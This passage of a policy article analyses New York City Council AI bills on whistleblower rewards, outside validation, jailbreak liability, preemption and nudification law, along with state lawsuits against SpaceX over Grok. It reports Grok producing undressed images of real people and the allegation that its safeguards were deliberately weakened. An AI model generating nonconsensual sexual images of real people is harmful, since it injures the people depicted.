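In another way the bill is much broader than the problem raised at the hearing, because it covers every kind of manipulated depiction, sexual or not. Williams defends it as a measure against deception, and told BKReader that AI "poses a serious threat to public trust" because it can show officials saying or doing things they never did. But the bill could also cover an obviously satirical picture of the mayor, and its summary mentions no exception for satire. In 1988 the Supreme Court protected a crude parody of the preacher Jerry Falwell because nobody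 could reasonably have taken it as fact. A bill limited to sexual images, but covering everyone, would be easier to defend and much closer to what the Council heard about Grok.

State lawmakers have a similar proposal. BillTrack50's *NY A00235* (2025) describes a bill that would require operators of AI image and audio systems to take reasonable steps against unauthorized realistic depictions of public officials. The bill has been in committee since January 2026. Because it covers only realistic depictions, it would exclude some satire. As a state law, it would also reach users outside the city.

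### Intro. 2605: paying whistleblowers

Menin's Intro. 2605 would give whistleblowers part of the fines or penalties recovered from AI companies that break the law. WNYC's *The NYC Council is tackling AI* described the proposal as a pilot and the first of its kind in the country. Published accounts of the bill do not specify the size of the share or who would decide on a payment.

People who report illegally idling trucks and buses to the city can already receive a quarter of the fine. At that rate, an employee whose evidence led to a $1 million fine against an AI company would receive $250,000. Menin told Chen before the first hearing that such employees "deserve to be protected, rewarded and heard." The money is meant to offset what they risk by speaking up, including a salary, company shares and future jobs in a small industry. Devin Kim, for example, says he lost his job after raising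 safety concerns.

Yet the bill would probably have paid Kim nothing, because any payment would be a share of a fine, and the city can fine a company only for breaking a law. When Kim left xAI in September 2025, no city law required an AI developer to train its models to refuse dangerous requests or to employ a certain number of safety staff, so everything he told the Council could be true without the city having a fine to collect. The value of Intro. 2605 therefore depends heavily on which rules the Council passes with it.

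The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, supports protecting employees and contractors who report genuine public safety concerns in good faith, but opposes paying them. On the Chamber's behalf, Tomkowitz (2026) argues in *Committee of the Whole Hearing on Artificial Intelligence Legislative Proposals* that payments may encourage speculative litigation and raise costs without improving safety. That objection is weaker if the city pays whistleblowers only from fines it has recovered, since a baseless tip would then earn nothing. City staff would still have to sort through baseless tips, and a large reward could tempt an employee to go to the city before telling a manager who might have fixed the problem.

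### The rest of Menin's package

Two other ideas in the package relate more closely to what went wrong with Grok. One would require outside validation and a kill switch for AI systems sold in the city, and the other would let New Yorkers sue AI companies when jailbroken tools harm them (Gioino, 2026, *New York City writes bill to rein in AI*).

Outside validation, the subject of Intro. 2602, could have helped the most. Before release, a tester could have used a few volunteers' photographs to check whether Grok would undress people. But the result would depend on which tests were required, since a validator that looked only at weapons and hacking would have missed the problem, as SpaceXAI's own model cards did. Tomkowitz objects that several of the bills would enforce standards that do not exist yet, and that mandatory validation could amount to government approval even for low-risk software.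 The Council could answer both objections by publishing the tests first and applying them only to high-risk functions, such as editing photographs of people.

The right to sue may be too narrow to cover Grok, because nobody has reported that Menin needed a jailbreak to get her picture. If the final law covers only jailbroken tools, a company could be liable for what its model produces after a jailbreak but not for what it produces in response to an ordinary request.

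### The city's algorithmic accountability office

New York City already has legislation for an Office of Algorithmic Accountability, but the office oversees only the city government's own tools, so it is not suited to investigating Grok. The Council approved the office in November 2025 through Intro. 199-A, which made it responsible for analyzing algorithmic tools that city agencies use, taking public input on them and correcting problems in how the city uses them. A companion bill from Menin, who was not yet Speaker, required the office to set standards for agencies that build or buy AI.

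The sponsor's account in New York City Council's *City Council Establishes New AI Oversight Office Other AI Initiatives* (2025) adds that the office would investigate complaints from the public. That description alone could cover a complaint about Grok, but the office's powers to correct problems concern agencies' use of AI. The office could examine Grok before a city department used it and might block that use, but it could not order SpaceXAI to change what Grok does for ordinary users on X.

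De La Rosa did not mention the office in her published remarks after the hearing. If she wants it to oversee private AI companies, the Council will have to amend the law.

Another bill would place that kind of oversight in the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection. Julie Won, who sits on De La Rosa's committee, introduced Intro. 919 in May 2026 to create an office of AI oversight there. According to intro.nyc's *NYC Council Introduction 919* (2026), the office would take complaints about AI that violates the consumer laws the department already enforces, and recommend action. It could consider a complaint that SpaceXAI had misled New Yorkers about Grok's safeguards. But a complaint about a harmful picture alone might not qualify, because it would have to involve a violation of an existing consumer law.

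The department's commissioner, Samuel Levine, favors a similar approach. According to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026), his AI strategy emphasizes enforcing existing laws and improving the city's ability to challenge technology companies. That could produce a case sooner than waiting for the Council to pass a new law.

### State and federal limits

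A city can pass its own laws on safety and welfare, but New York courts strike down local laws that conflict with state law or enter a field the state has reserved for itself. The state's RAISE Act requires developers of the most powerful AI models to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. The governor signed amendments to it as chapter 96 of the laws of 2026, according to the New York Insurance Association's *Bills on the Move* (2026). Tomkowitz argues that the Council should now ask whether its own bills are necessary.

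That argument is strongest against city rules on reporting AI incidents or testing powerful models, which overlap with the RAISE Act. It is weaker for sexualized images, since the RAISE Act is mainly about catastrophic harm. But MultiState's *New York Passes Sweeping AI Legislation Targeting Chatbots and Pricing* (2026) describes a shift in this year's state legislative session from regulating developers to regulating applications. Lewis (2026), in *Here's where key legislation stands with Gov. Kathy Hochul*, reports that the governor has signed a law limiting the chatbot features available to children. Each new state law gives companies another possible conflict to raise against a city rule.

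The city has regulated private companies' AI before. In 2021 it passed Local Law 144, which requires employers to have the software they use to make hiring decisions audited for race and sex bias. The New York City Public Advocate's *Artificially Inevitable* (2026) calls the law a national first. The state comptroller later found critical flaws in how the Council defined the law's terms and how the city carried it out, as Queens Ledger's *CM Won Introduces AI Oversight Bill* reported. The law is a useful precedent, but it applies to employers hiring in New York City, who are much easier to supervise than a developer in Texas.

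Federal politics are a separate risk. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop Senator Ted Cruz's proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws. President Trump then created a Justice Department task force to sue states over such laws. Gioino reports that Colorado, the task force's first target, gutted its AI law five weeks after the government sued. The president can't cancel a state or city law by himself, because only the Constitution, an act of Congress or a valid federal regulation can override it. But the threat of a lawsuit may lead a state, or New York City, to weaken its law rather than pay to defend it.

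Menin thinks Washington's inaction is a reason for cities to lead. She told Gioino that New York regulates barber shops and nail salons while AI has very little regulation. The comparison supports having rules, but the city can't inspect SpaceXAI's servers in Tennessee the way it can inspect a nail salon in Queens, and any rule that changes Grok may affect people far outside New York.

### Minnesota as an example

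Several laws already deal with sexual deepfakes after somebody shares them. In 2023, New York made it a crime to share one without the depicted person's consent and with intent to harm them. The federal Take It Down Act of 2025 requires platforms such as X to remove nonconsensual intimate images within 48 hours of a valid request. Neither law directly requires an image generator to refuse a request to create such an image.

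Minnesota has a law on that earlier stage, nudification, the use of software to turn an ordinary photograph of someone into a nude one. xAI sued over the law in July 2026. Any similar rule in New York City would probably face legal challenges too. To see the main difficulties, suppose a user in Minneapolis uploads a photograph of a colleague, Grok returns a picture of her undressed, and Minnesota tries to hold the company liable.

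The company could invoke Section 230 of the federal Communications Decency Act of 1996. It stops courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that somebody else provided, and it overrides conflicting state and local laws. The law would be a strong defense if the user had made the picture with other software and posted it on X. In August 2025, after X and others sued, a federal judge relied on Section 230 to strike down a California law that required large platforms to block deceptive election deepfakes.

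The defense is much weaker for a picture Grok made. Section 230 does not protect a company from liability for material it created, even "in part". Grok supplied the naked body, which is the harmful part of the picture, though the company could say that the user supplied the photograph and the idea. On X, Grok's own account also publishes the result, so it is hard to argue that somebody else provided it.

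Free speech is a harder problem for Minnesota. Pictures are a form of expression, and a law that restricts them because of what they show usually has to serve a compelling purpose and go no further than necessary. The state can point to the serious harm done to the woman in the picture. In 2020, Minnesota's supreme court upheld a law against sharing private sexual images without consent. But that law punished people for sharing images, while a rule for software applies before anyone shares one and can also block a picture that the person shown agreed to.

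A law limited to nonconsensual images is easier to defend in court, but consent is so hard to check that the company might have to block all sexual edits of real people to comply. SpaceXAI could hardly say that a complete block would ruin a legitimate business, because its own policy has forbidden users from undressing real people since August. It could reasonably object to a heavy fine for every picture that gets past a well-designed filter, but a law could address that by requiring reasonable safeguards instead of perfect results.

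Location matters even more for a city than for a state. The restriction X announced in January applied where such pictures were illegal. If Grok's filters still work that way, a New York City ban could change what Grok does for a user in Queens, but a user in New Jersey could still upload a photograph of the same woman. If the city tried to prevent that, the company could argue that the city was regulating business nationwide. That argument has been harder to win since 2023, when the Supreme Court upheld a California law on pork even though it affected farmers in other states.

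A decision in the Minnesota case would not bind a New York court, but it could help the Council draft a better bill, particularly if the judge distinguishes what Grok generates from what users post.

### Oregon and Virginia sue

On 23 November 2026 the attorneys general of Oregon and Virginia, both Democrats, sued SpaceX and other Musk companies over Grok's sexualized images. Barmann (2026), in *Two States File Lawsuits Against X and SpaceX Over Sexualized Images*, reports that each state investigated before suing. The attorneys general want better safeguards in Grok and compensation for the harm to consumers.

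The most serious claim is that the companies weakened Grok's safeguards on purpose. In Virginia's lawsuit, Attorney General Jay Jones says they removed standard protections to bring a lagging product to tens of millions of new users, and marketed a "spicy mode" built to produce nudity. He calls the weak safeguards "not a failure but a feature". Oregon's attorney general, Dan Rayfield, similarly accused the companies of promoting the lack of safety measures as "spicy mode".

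To prove the claim, the states will need evidence connecting that mode to pictures of real people, such as messages in which managers discussed the risk and decided to accept it. Kim's testimony about "tasteful nudes" suggests that managers may have had such discussions, though he left before the worst of the episode.

Jones also says that xAI and X repeatedly told consumers they were protected from abuse when they were not. This claim may be easier to prove, since a court can compare the companies' public promises with what Grok did afterwards. It also avoids much of the legal difficulty in the Minnesota example, because Section 230 does not protect a company's own statements about its product and the First Amendment does not protect misleading advertising.

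Virginia is asking for $2,500 for each willful violation of its consumer protection law, with the number of violations to be settled at trial. The total could be small if each misleading announcement counts as one violation, but if each picture does, 200,000 pictures would cost $500 million, roughly what SpaceX has set aside for possible litigation losses.

The company responded under its newest name, SpaceXSI. It called child sexual abuse material "abhorrent", whether real or AI-generated, and said Grok had no place for such material or for explicit images of real people made without their consent. It also said anyone who tries to create such material should be prosecuted. Musk had similarly blamed users in January. The statement, as Barmann quotes it, does not address the accusation that the company deliberately weakened its safeguards.

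Neither state appears to have relied on the Council's hearing. Barmann's account of the lawsuits does not mention it, and the main allegations concern marketing and images from months earlier. The states could still use what the Council heard. Menin's test is a recent example of Grok producing the kind of image the company says it prohibits, and the states could question Kim under oath in much more detail than the Council did.

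New York might not need a new AI law to bring a similar case. The New York Insurance Association's bulletin also lists a 2026 law, chapter 94, that expands the state attorney general's power to act against unfair, deceptive and abusive business practices.
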